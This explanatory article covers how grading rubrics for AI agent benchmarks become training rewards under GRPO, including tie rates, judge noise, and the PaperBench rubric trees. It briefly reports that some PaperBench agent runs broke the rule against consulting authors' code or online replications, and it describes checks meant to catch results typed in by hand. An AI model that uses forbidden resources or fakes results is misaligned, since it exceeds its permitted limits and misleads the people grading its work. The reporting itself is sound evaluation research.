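# Granularity of grading criteria in agent benchmarks and its use as a training reward

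## How a rubric becomes a grade and a grade becomes a reward

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI agent can do. The agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to run code, edit files, search the web or click through a website. Each task consists of an instruction and an environment, meaning the files, programs and simulated applications the agent acts on. When the agent stops, a grader scores its work. The grader may be a human expert, an ordinary program (such as a suite of software tests), or a second language model, called a judge.

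Some benchmarks record only whether the agent solved the task. Others grade against a rubric, a written list or tree of criteria that can run to hundreds of checks for a single task. AI developers also train models on graded tasks by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and use the grade as the reward. With a detailed rubric, a nearly finished piece of work gets a higher reward than an empty folder. But hundreds of criteria take a lot of work to write and apply, and they affect training only where the model's attempts differ on them.

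### One attempt, three grades

Suppose an agent receives twelve monthly sales files, some with duplicate records. Its task is to write a script that totals revenue by region, save a table of the totals, and write a short memo naming the region with the most revenue. The agent's script reads all twelve files, runs without errors, and saves the table, but it doesn't remove the duplicates, so the totals are too high. The memo still names the right region because the duplicates don't change the order of the regions.

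A pass-or-fail grader that compares the totals with a reference answer gives this attempt 0. A rubric splits the same task into requirements called criteria, some of which are split further into sub-criteria. Criteria that aren't split further are called leaves, and the judge grades only these, usually as met or not met. Each criterion can also have a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to neighbouring criteria.

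| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight within the branch) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code (1) | Script reads all twelve files (1) | met |
| Code (1) | Script removes duplicates (1) | not met |
| Execution (1) | Script runs from a clean start (1) | met |
| Execution (1) | Script saves the table (1) | met |
| Result (2) | Totals match the reference (3) | not met |
| Result (2) | Memo names the right region (1) | met |

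The rubric yields 4/6, or 0.67, as a flat list of six equal criteria, but 0.50 as a two-level tree. In the tree, the code branch scores 0.5 and the execution branch scores 1. The result branch scores 0.25 because its failed leaf has three times the weight of its passed leaf. The result branch has twice the weight of each of the other two, so the weighted average is (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.50.

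So the same work earns 0, 0.67 or 0.50. The two higher scores are partial credit, a score above zero for an attempt that meets some criteria and misses others. Many benchmarks instead use an all-pass rule, which counts a task as solved only if the attempt meets every criterion. That is reasonable here because anyone who needed the totals would get the wrong numbers. However, an agent that wrote no script at all would also get 0, which is a reasonable objection to the rule.

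Benchmark builders can mix the approaches. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists binary scoring, in which every grader must pass; weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold; and hybrids of the two. With a threshold of 0.6, the tree's score of 0.50 becomes a plain failure, and the rubric's detail is lost before anyone can train on it.

### The weighted sum and the tree

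The standard formula for turning a rubric into a training reward comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI. For a prompt *x* and a response *ŷ*, with *k* criteria, they define

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j* and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. This is additive aggregation: add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, then divide by the total weight. The judge looks at each criterion separately.

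Gunjal and colleagues worked with questions in medicine and science, not with agent tasks. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items and sorted the items into four categories. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the error adds to the score.

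Pass-or-fail grading is the case *k* = 1. If the only criterion is an automatic check, such as a match with the known answer, the formula reduces to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. An all-pass rule over several criteria instead multiplies the verdicts, so a single 0 makes the product 0, and no choice of weights in the sum can reproduce that.

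Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This method got the best results overall, and they say fixed weighted sums may be brittle. But with a weighted sum, anyone can trace a score back to the verdicts behind it. Wolfe also points out this trade-off in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*.

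For a tree, the same average applies at every level. The score of a node *v* is

$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{u} w_u \, s(u)}{\sum_{u} w_u}$$

with the sums running over the children *u* of *v*, and with *s* equal to 1 or 0 at a leaf. A program starts at the leaves and works up to the root, whose score is the grade. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, use exactly this rule.

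Multiplying the weight shares along each path from root to leaf turns a tree into a flat weighted list. In the sales task, the leaf for correct totals holds 2/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the grade and each of the other five leaves holds 1/8. A flat list with weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1 would give every possible attempt the same score as the tree, so depth alone doesn't help separate attempts. The tree is useful because adding checks to one part of the rubric doesn't change that part's share of the grade. If an author splits "removes duplicates" into ten smaller checks, code still makes up a quarter of the grade in the tree, whereas 11 of the 15 items in an equal-weight list would be about code.

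### What GRPO does with the number

In reinforcement learning for language models, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. The grader gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make rollouts with high rewards more likely. This leaves open what counts as a high reward, since a reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one.

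An older algorithm, PPO, answers this with a second network of about the same size as the policy, which learns to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with a comparison. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for the same task and computes for each one an advantage:

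$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16.

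Four rollouts are enough to show the mechanism. Rollout A is the attempt described above. In rollout B, the script reads all the files but crashes. Rollout C meets every criterion except the one for totals, because it counts refunds as sales. Rollout D runs and saves its table, but it reads only half the files and names the wrong region.

| Rollout | All-pass reward | Advantage | Tree reward | Advantage |
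|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.26 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | +1.26 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.63 |

Under the all-pass rule, all four rewards equal their mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The advantages are therefore all 0, which makes this a zero-variance group. The four rollouts used computing time without changing the policy, even though C came close and B hardly started.

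The advantages are zero because the four scores are equal, not because they are low. Four perfect rollouts would also produce zeros, as would four rollouts that all score 0.50. For right-or-wrong rewards, *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the remaining groups fill the batch. Learning does not always need partial credit. If one of the four rollouts had solved the task outright, the all-pass rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, which is a usable signal.

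The tree and the flat list both separate all four rollouts and give them exactly the same advantages, although the tree scored rollout A at 0.50 and the flat list scored it at 0.67. The two weightings differ only on the leaf for correct totals, which all four rollouts failed. A leaf that every rollout fails, or that every rollout passes, does not affect the comparison, whatever its weight. The leaves for running the script and saving the table got the same verdict as each other in every rollout, so they worked as a single criterion with double weight. The six leaves therefore produced four distinct patterns of verdicts that could affect the update for this group of rollouts.

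Granularity is the number of leaves per task and sub-criteria per criterion. Effective resolution is how well the score separates the attempts the current policy makes. It depends on the policy as much as on the rubric, and it changes during training. For example, once the model learns to remove duplicates every time, the leaf that checks for them no longer helps separate its attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits what a detailed rubric can do, because it removes the scale of the rewards. If three rollouts score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single complete success among three failures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since groups with little variation in their rewards get larger advantages. Such small differences cannot arise within a group when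 rewards are pass-or-fail, but they can when a rubric has a hundred leaves, and a single mistaken verdict by the judge on a minor leaf would be enough to cause one.

The other limit is that GRPO in its basic form gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout. The judge may have found that the agent read the files correctly but forgot the duplicates, but the update applies one number to the whole attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, which is a separate design choice. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training environments, distinguishes the density of feedback, meaning how often it arrives, from its granularity. A rubric with 500 leaves that a judge applies once, at the end of a long task, gives feedback that is fine-grained but sparse.

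### Ranking models and ranking attempts

Benchmarks and training environments differ little technically. *Customizing Benchmarks*, a documentation page from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, shows evaluation and reinforcement learning running through the same software interface. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that customers use the same environments for both. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

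A benchmark has to rank models correctly on average over many tasks, and coarse grades are often good enough for that. If one model solves 40% of 500 independent tasks and another solves 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the gap is clear even though each task is graded only pass or fail. Training with GRPO instead requires correctly ranking several attempts by one model at the same task. If two attempts of different quality get the same grade, grades from other tasks can't show which was better.

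A rubric can easily rank models correctly and still provide no training signal. If a stronger model meets the same four of six leaves on every attempt and a weaker model meets the same two, the rubric always ranks them correctly, but every GRPO group for either model has zero variance. Conversely, a judge that scores every attempt at one task 0.2 too high inflates the published result but doesn't affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The division by total weight in the Rubrics as Rewards formula also cancels in GRPO, because all rollouts of a task share the same denominator.

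Evaluation and training often need tasks of different difficulty. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do, and expects pass rates near 100% on them. A drop in the pass rate signals a problem, but tests that the agent almost always passes are nearly useless as a pass-or-fail reward. Barber and Denain report that several of their interviewees want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always passes. Partial credit could help with tasks the model always fails, because its attempts may fail at different points.

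There is some direct evidence that accurate ranking does not guarantee good training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models, networks that learn to score responses from examples of human preference. Models with high accuracy on the benchmark also tended to do well at picking the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended heavily on the training setup. The study covers chat responses and learned scorers, so it supports the point about agent rubrics only by analogy.

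### From evaluation to training, 2025 to 2026

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where teachers use them to make marking consistent. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of grading. Holistic grading gives one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. By their account, rubrics for language models served mainly to evaluate outputs until about 2023. Wolfe describes a slow transition from general judging instructions to rubrics as the instructions grew more detailed, and does not credit any single paper with the change.

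*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces training on written criteria to two methods from AI safety. Constitutional AI (2022) used a fixed set of written principles to produce feedback for training, and Rule Based Rewards (2024) turned natural-language rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour. These principles and rules were general, and the use of criteria written for individual tasks came from evaluation. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, or just under ten per dialogue.

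Gunjal and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2025. They gave each training question its own rubric, used the weighted sum of the verdicts as the reward in GRPO, and included HealthBench among their tests. Other groups were training on checklists at about the same time, but later work has largely kept Gunjal and colleagues' form of the weighted sum. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and studies such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) build on it for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

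By August 2026, Shan and Shao's survey cited technical reports suggesting that the makers of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing training data, though the reports only partly document the practice. The survey still lists agents among the emerging areas for the method. The main difficulty it names for agents is credit assignment, or working out which of the many actions in a long rollout earned the reward.

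## What the arithmetic says about fine and coarse rewards

Whether a longer rubric separates more of a policy's rollouts depends mostly on how often the policy meets each criterion and how strongly the criteria are correlated. Judging errors also matter, because GRPO can turn a tiny error into a large update.

### How often a whole group ties

Take a pass-or-fail task that the policy solves 2% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so GRPO learns nothing from roughly six groups in seven. For any success rate *p* and group size *G*, the probability of a tie is

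$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where the first term covers groups in which every rollout succeeds. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small Llama model over 64 attempts at each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would tie, and that 17% would still tie with groups of 64. In their simulated training run the share of ties rose over time, because the policy came to solve more and more of the problems on every attempt.

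Now suppose the task has twenty equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each one 2% of the time, independently of the others. A group of eight rollouts then produces 160 verdicts, and the chance that all of them are failures is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. Ties at higher scores are too rare to change this figure. A pass-or-fail grader with a 2% pass rate would need groups of 160 rollouts to make ties as rare.

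This result depends heavily on independence. If the script in a coding task doesn't start, every criterion about its output fails too. When all twenty criteria stand or fall together, each rollout meets either all of them or none, and the figure returns to 85%. Most real rubrics lie somewhere in between:

| How the twenty criteria behave | Groups of eight with only failures |
|---|---|
| All independent | 4% |
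| Ten pairs that stand or fall together | 20% |
| Four blocks of five | 52% |
| Two blocks of ten | 72% |
| One block of twenty | 85% |

Chen and colleagues point to research on dependencies between criteria. Real rubrics contain prerequisites, and a flat weighted sum ignores them, so it can give credit for a criterion even when its prerequisite has failed.

Extra criteria also help much less on tasks of medium difficulty. If a policy solves a pass-or-fail task half the time, all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward only 0.8% of the time, so a finer rubric has almost no ties to break. Twenty criteria that the policy never meets are no better than one. Rubrics still produce some ties in practice. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), 5.8% of pairs of rollouts on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions got equal rubric rewards.

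*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the benefit of finer grading as a larger number of possible rewards. A pass-or-fail grader can give only two rewards. Twenty pass-or-fail criteria can give 21 if their weights are equal, and up to 2²⁰, or about a million, if the weights are all different. But a group of eight rollouts can receive at most eight different rewards, and fewer when criteria pass or fail together.

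### What the all-pass rule discards

Suppose the policy is much better and meets each of twenty independent criteria 90% of the time. The average rollout meets 18 of them, but only about 12% of rollouts (0.9²⁰) succeed under the all-pass rule.

About 35% of groups of eight would then contain only failures. With the weighted sum, fewer than one group in 10,000 would tie. The policy can still learn from a 12% success rate, because the other 65% of groups contain at least one success and almost always at least one failure. The all-pass rule also responds strongly to improvement when the policy already meets most criteria. If the policy improves from 90% to 95% on every criterion, its pass rate triples to 36%, while its average partial-credit score rises only from 0.90 to 0.95.

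Splitting a rubric into smaller pieces while keeping the all-pass rule makes the reward sparser. With 500 independent leaves, a policy that meets each one 99% of the time passes all of them in 0.7% of rollouts. If failures cluster in a few bad rollouts, the pass rate is higher, up to 90% in the first example and 99% in this one.

### How much judging noise averages out

The other argument for many criteria is that errors by the judge partly cancel. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion has mean zero and variance τ², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation *r*. The total score is the average of *n* verdicts, so its error has variance

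$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\tau^2 + n(n-1)r\tau^2\right] = \tau^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The first term in the brackets adds up the *n* variances, and the second adds up the covariances between different criteria. With independent errors the result would be τ²/*n*. The *n* correlated criteria therefore reduce noise only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

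As *n* grows, this effective number approaches 1/*r* and stops there.

| Criteria written down | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 500 | 45.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of only 0.1, twenty criteria are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and 500 are equivalent to about 10. The first twenty therefore provide most of the available benefit.

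Bhattarai and colleagues derive the case in which errors are independent. For unequal weights they replace *n* with

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

and they offer this as a reason to prefer scoring by criteria over a single overall judgement. They also say plainly that systematic or correlated errors do not average away. For unequal weights and correlated errors together, the effective number is 1/((1 − *r*)/*M*eff + *r*), which has the same ceiling of 1/*r*.

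Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment does not show how much averaging took place. They generated questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, with 5 to 10 weighted criteria for each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The judge, but not the policy, could read the source passage. The average rubric score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. But they did only one training run, did not compare it with training on a pass-or-fail or overall score, and had no measurements of the judge's reliability. The judge also scored all the criteria in one reply, so one misreading of an answer could easily have affected several scores.

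The last column of the table uses a measured correlation. Teachers who like an essay tend to mark it up on every trait, which educational researchers call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve language-model judges. After adjustment for factors such as a judge's severity, what remained of the judge's scores on different traits of the same essay had an average correlation of 0.264, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The average is only a rough guide because these values vary a good deal with the method of calibration, and essay traits are broader than the leaves of an agent rubric.

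Adding judges runs into the same limit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206 were worth 3.5 independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were typically worth between one and two independent ratings.

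Even when the judge's errors are independent, adding criteria makes a comparison between rollouts more reliable only if the real difference between them grows faster than the noise. Suppose the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random and compares two rollouts. The typical error in the difference between their total scores is about 1.4 criteria for a rubric of 20 and 6.9 criteria for a rubric of 500. If the rollouts truly differ on a tenth of the criteria, the real difference grows from 2 to 50, and the longer rubric is far more reliable. If the 480 extra criteria check only things that both rollouts do equally well, the real difference stays at 2 while the error still grows to 6.9. Criteria that every rollout passes therefore add noise unless the judge is perfect.

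Enough noise in the rewards makes GRPO push in the wrong direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives this effect for random, normally distributed errors. In a group of eight, if the noise is as large as the true spread in rewards, a rollout whose true reward is one standard deviation above the group's average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. If the noise is twice as large, this rises to 30%. Most rollouts are closer to the average, so errors reverse their advantages more often.

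### A leaf's share of the score

How far one wrong verdict moves the total depends on the leaf's share of the grade. As in the sales task, this is the product of the weight fractions along the path from the root to the leaf:

$$\text{share}(\ell) = \prod_{v \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} \frac{w_v}{\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{children of } v\text{'s parent}} w_u}$$

The shares of all the leaves add up to 1. By the formula for unequal weights, the six leaves of the sales task average out independent noise only as well as 4.6 equally weighted leaves would.

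Large trees can have much more uneven leaf weights without anyone intending it, because splitting a branch more finely reduces the weight of each of its leaves. For example, a tree with 500 leaves might have five branches of equal weight, one with 4 leaves and the other four with 124 each. Every weight in the rubric is 1, yet each leaf in the smallest branch holds 5% of the grade and each of the others holds 0.16%, a ratio of 31 to 1. If errors on the leaves are independent, the 500 leaves average out those errors only about as well as 89 equally weighted leaves would.

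### When one wrong verdict sets the update

In the earlier example, a rollout that led three others by 0.01 got an advantage of +1.73, and a smaller lead would have earned it the same. Suppose now that eight rollouts deserve exactly the same score, but the judge wrongly passes one leaf in one of them. If the leaf's share is δ, that rollout now scores δ more than the other seven. The group's mean rises by δ/8, so the rollout lies 7δ/8 above it, and the standard deviation is √7 δ/8. Its advantage is

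$$A = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes a leaf criterion that the other seven fail, and their scores are otherwise equal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the leaf's share of the total score, so the lone rollout gets an advantage of 2.6 and the other seven each get −0.38, whatever that share is. The lone rollout's advantage is √(*G* − 1) for a group of size *G*, so it rises to 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

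*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any reward that changes in small steps. Its figure for groups of eight is 2.47 because it uses the sample standard deviation. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid the problem because, in any group of eight with both passes and failures, their standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so the divisor changes little from one group to the next. The small constant in GRPO's denominator offers limited protection. With the paper's value of 0.0001, a leaf worth 1/500 of the grade still produces an advantage of 2.3.

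One paper trained models to recommend films, books and music, and one of its rewards scored each title by the fraction of human advisers who had named it. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on list length, trained normally, so the paper describes the divergence as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

This kind of error has many more chances to occur with a fine rubric. Suppose the judge gets one verdict in a thousand wrong. With 20 leaves, a group of eight rollouts involves 160 verdicts, and about 15% of groups contain at least one mistake. With 500 leaves, a group involves 4,000 verdicts, and the share rises to 98%. Eight equally good rollouts would then almost never tie exactly, so a low rate of ties is weak evidence that a reward separates good work from bad. Random mistakes partly cancel over many groups,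 but a consistent mistake, such as accepting a claim because the agent states it confidently, pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

Several variants of GRPO change how it treats groups whose rewards vary little. The table compares them for groups of eight, assuming rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch (all the rollouts in one training step).

| Method | Advantage of the only full success | Advantage from one wrong leaf worth 1/500 |
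|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| GRPO, discarding exact ties | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Subtracting the mean only | 0.875 | 0.00175 |
| Dividing by the batch's standard deviation | 4.4 | 0.009 |
| GRPO, discarding low-variance groups | 2.65 | None if the filter drops the group |

DAPO's filter does not address the problem, because it removes only groups with no variation, and a single wrong leaf is enough to keep a group in the batch.

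*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in score remains a small advantage. The paper's own reason for dropping the division was that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A leave-one-out baseline, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. But it keeps small differences small only without the division. Bhattarai and colleagues combine this baseline with division by the standard deviation, so in their groups of 32 a single stray rollout would get an advantage of about 5.7.

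Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also keeps small differences small and adjusts the overall scale of the rewards. Li and colleagues tested this too, but their 2-billion-parameter model did better with the usual division by each group's standard deviation.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on tasks such as planning, web navigation and running code, discards near-ties as well as exact ones. It ranks tasks by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance. This improved performance across the paper's tasks. A group whose rewards vary only because of one tiny leaf would rank near the bottom. So would a group with small but real differences, and the computing time spent on its rollouts would be wasted.

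The division can be worth keeping. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an adaptive step size, which allows larger steps on questions where the objective curves less, and proves faster convergence under certain assumptions. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing is useful when the true differences within a group are large relative to the errors, but it magnifies the noise when the scores are noisy and close together. In that paper's experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%, but it made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. A rubric with hundreds of leaves and a fallible judge is more like the learned reward model.

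### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Theoretical work on reward models reaches a related conclusion. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. They prove that this time is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the reward under the initial policy}\right)^{-1/3}$$

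with other factors held fixed. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurately the reward ranks the outputs. A reward that ranks every pair correctly but gives all the likely outputs nearly the same score can teach arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one teaches quickly. They also prove that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. This fits the RewardBench 2 results.

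The proofs assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, as if the policy could be sampled without limit. The comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, with no division by the group's standard deviation. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

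Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on chat prompts. One reward ranked every pair of outputs correctly but squeezed the scores together. True quality, as measured by a separate reward model, improved more slowly with this reward than with learned rewards that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs correctly. Across the rewards they tried, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the data. Accuracy still mattered later in training, when true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate rewards and sometimes fell.

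Wang and colleagues' agent experiments support this. They sorted training tasks into six groups by reward variance and measured how much the task reward and regularisation each contributed to the updates. Regularisation keeps the policy close to its starting point and its outputs varied. The task reward's contribution grew with variance while regularisation's stayed the same, so the updates on low-variance tasks had little to do with the task.

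Partial credit can lower the variance of the reward. A pass-or-fail task with a 2% success rate has a reward variance of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The average of twenty independent criteria, each met 2% of the time, has one twentieth of that variance. By the formula of Razin and colleagues, the minimum training time would rise by a factor of about 2.7, even though the tie rate falls from 85% to 4%. The two calculations disagree about whether partial credit helps because the theorem assumes exact gradients, which fully include the effect of a rare success, whereas a real group of eight usually contains no success. The lower variance still matters for methods that only subtract the mean, since their updates shrink with the spread of the scores. A higher learning rate can make up for this when all the tasks have similarly fine rubrics, but if some tasks are pass-or-fail, those would tend to dominate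 the updates.

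## PaperBench, the most detailed published rubric tree

PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each paper has its own rubric, and the rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. OpenAI also published leaf counts for every paper, scores for each type of leaf and the results of repeated attempts. Readers can use these figures to compare the number of criteria in the rubrics with the number that distinguished between attempts.

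### From a paper to a score

The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify details. It must write all the code itself. It may not look at the authors' code or at other replications online. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of their 646 runs broke this rule, and scored those runs 0. The agent doesn't see the rubric. It is told that it can earn partial credit, weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions, but it must work out which parts those are. In the main experiments, each agent had up to 12 hours and one GPU.

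The agent must submit a code repository containing a script, reproduce.sh, that runs every experiment. After the attempt, the benchmark copies the repository to a fresh virtual machine and runs the script there. This lets the grader distinguish results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed into a file. The scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few of them repeated the papers' experiments in full.

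A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then grades each leaf separately as 1 or 0. It reads the paper, the leaf's requirement, some of the requirements before it in the tree, and the most relevant files from the submission. The benchmark's main score is the average grade over the 20 papers.

### How the rubrics divide a paper

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors reviewed it over several rounds. Each criterion's weight reflects its importance to the paper, not its difficulty. The engineers split the criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

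Most leaves must take much less time to grade than that limit allows. At 15 minutes each, the 416 leaves of an average rubric would take 104 hours, whereas Starace and colleagues report that experts needed tens of hours per paper. The rule makes leaves easy to check, but it doesn't ensure that different attempts get different scores on them. Starace and colleagues also say that a more reliable judge would need less splitting, so some of the detail is there to help the judge.

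One branch of a real rubric shows how far the splitting goes. It belongs to a paper on functional reward encodings (FRE), a method for training an agent that can later pursue many different goals. From the root to a leaf, the requirements are, in shortened form:

1. The submission reproduces the paper.
2. It implements the necessary methods (weight 3).
3. It implements the FRE model architecture.
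4. It implements the encoder-decoder network.
5. It implements the encoder.
6. The encoder sorts each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

The last requirement is a leaf, and a programmer could meet it with a line or two of code. The rubric has 437 leaves, so the average leaf accounts for about 0.23% of the grade. Leaves also occur higher in the tree. For example, one sibling of the fourth requirement is a leaf whose only criterion is that the implementation combines an encoder-decoder network with a policy that uses its output.

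Each leaf has one of three types, which determines what the judge checks and which files it receives. The examples below come from the rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper on predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after further training.

| Leaf type | Example | Evidence shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The code generates and scores a model's predictions on a test set, to build two datasets the paper needs | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh |
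| Execution | The script ran the evaluation of one forecasting method in every listed configuration and recorded the scores | The same, plus the log of the reproduction run |
| Result Match | The recorded scores show that removing one term from the method lowers its accuracy in every setup | Documentation, reproduce.sh, the log and the output files, but no source code |

The last two examples concern the same experiment. An agent can earn the Execution leaf by running the comparison and still fail the Result Match leaf because the numbers differ in the wrong direction.

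In principle, Result Match leaves alone would be enough, because a submission that matches the paper's results has replicated it. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so scores would rise gradually as agents improve. They also considered grading only code, since fully correct code would produce the right results, but nobody can reliably confirm that code is correct without running it.

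The three types form a rough chain of prerequisites, but the scoring rule mostly ignores this order. Later siblings tend to depend on earlier ones, but the rubric doesn't record which leaf depends on which. Starace and colleagues list this as a weakness and suggest dependency graphs. They do enforce one dependency by giving a submission without reproduce.sh 0 on every Execution and Result Match leaf.

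### Counting leaves and sub-criteria

The rubrics contain 11,218 criteria at all levels, of which 8,316 are leaves. The other 2,902 are split further. Every criterion except the 20 roots is a sub-criterion of exactly one other, so the average number of sub-criteria per split criterion is

$$\frac{11{,}218 - 20}{11{,}218 - 8{,}316} = \frac{11{,}198}{2{,}902} \approx 3.9$$

For a single rubric with *N* criteria and *L* leaves, the same calculation gives (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *L*). The result ranges from 2.6 for a paper on selecting small training sets to 6.1 for one on adapting image models with masks.

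| Paper | All criteria | Leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Sub-criteria per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | 94 | 69 | 58 | 7 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Sample-specific masks | 396 | 331 | 87 | 223 | 21 | 6.1 |
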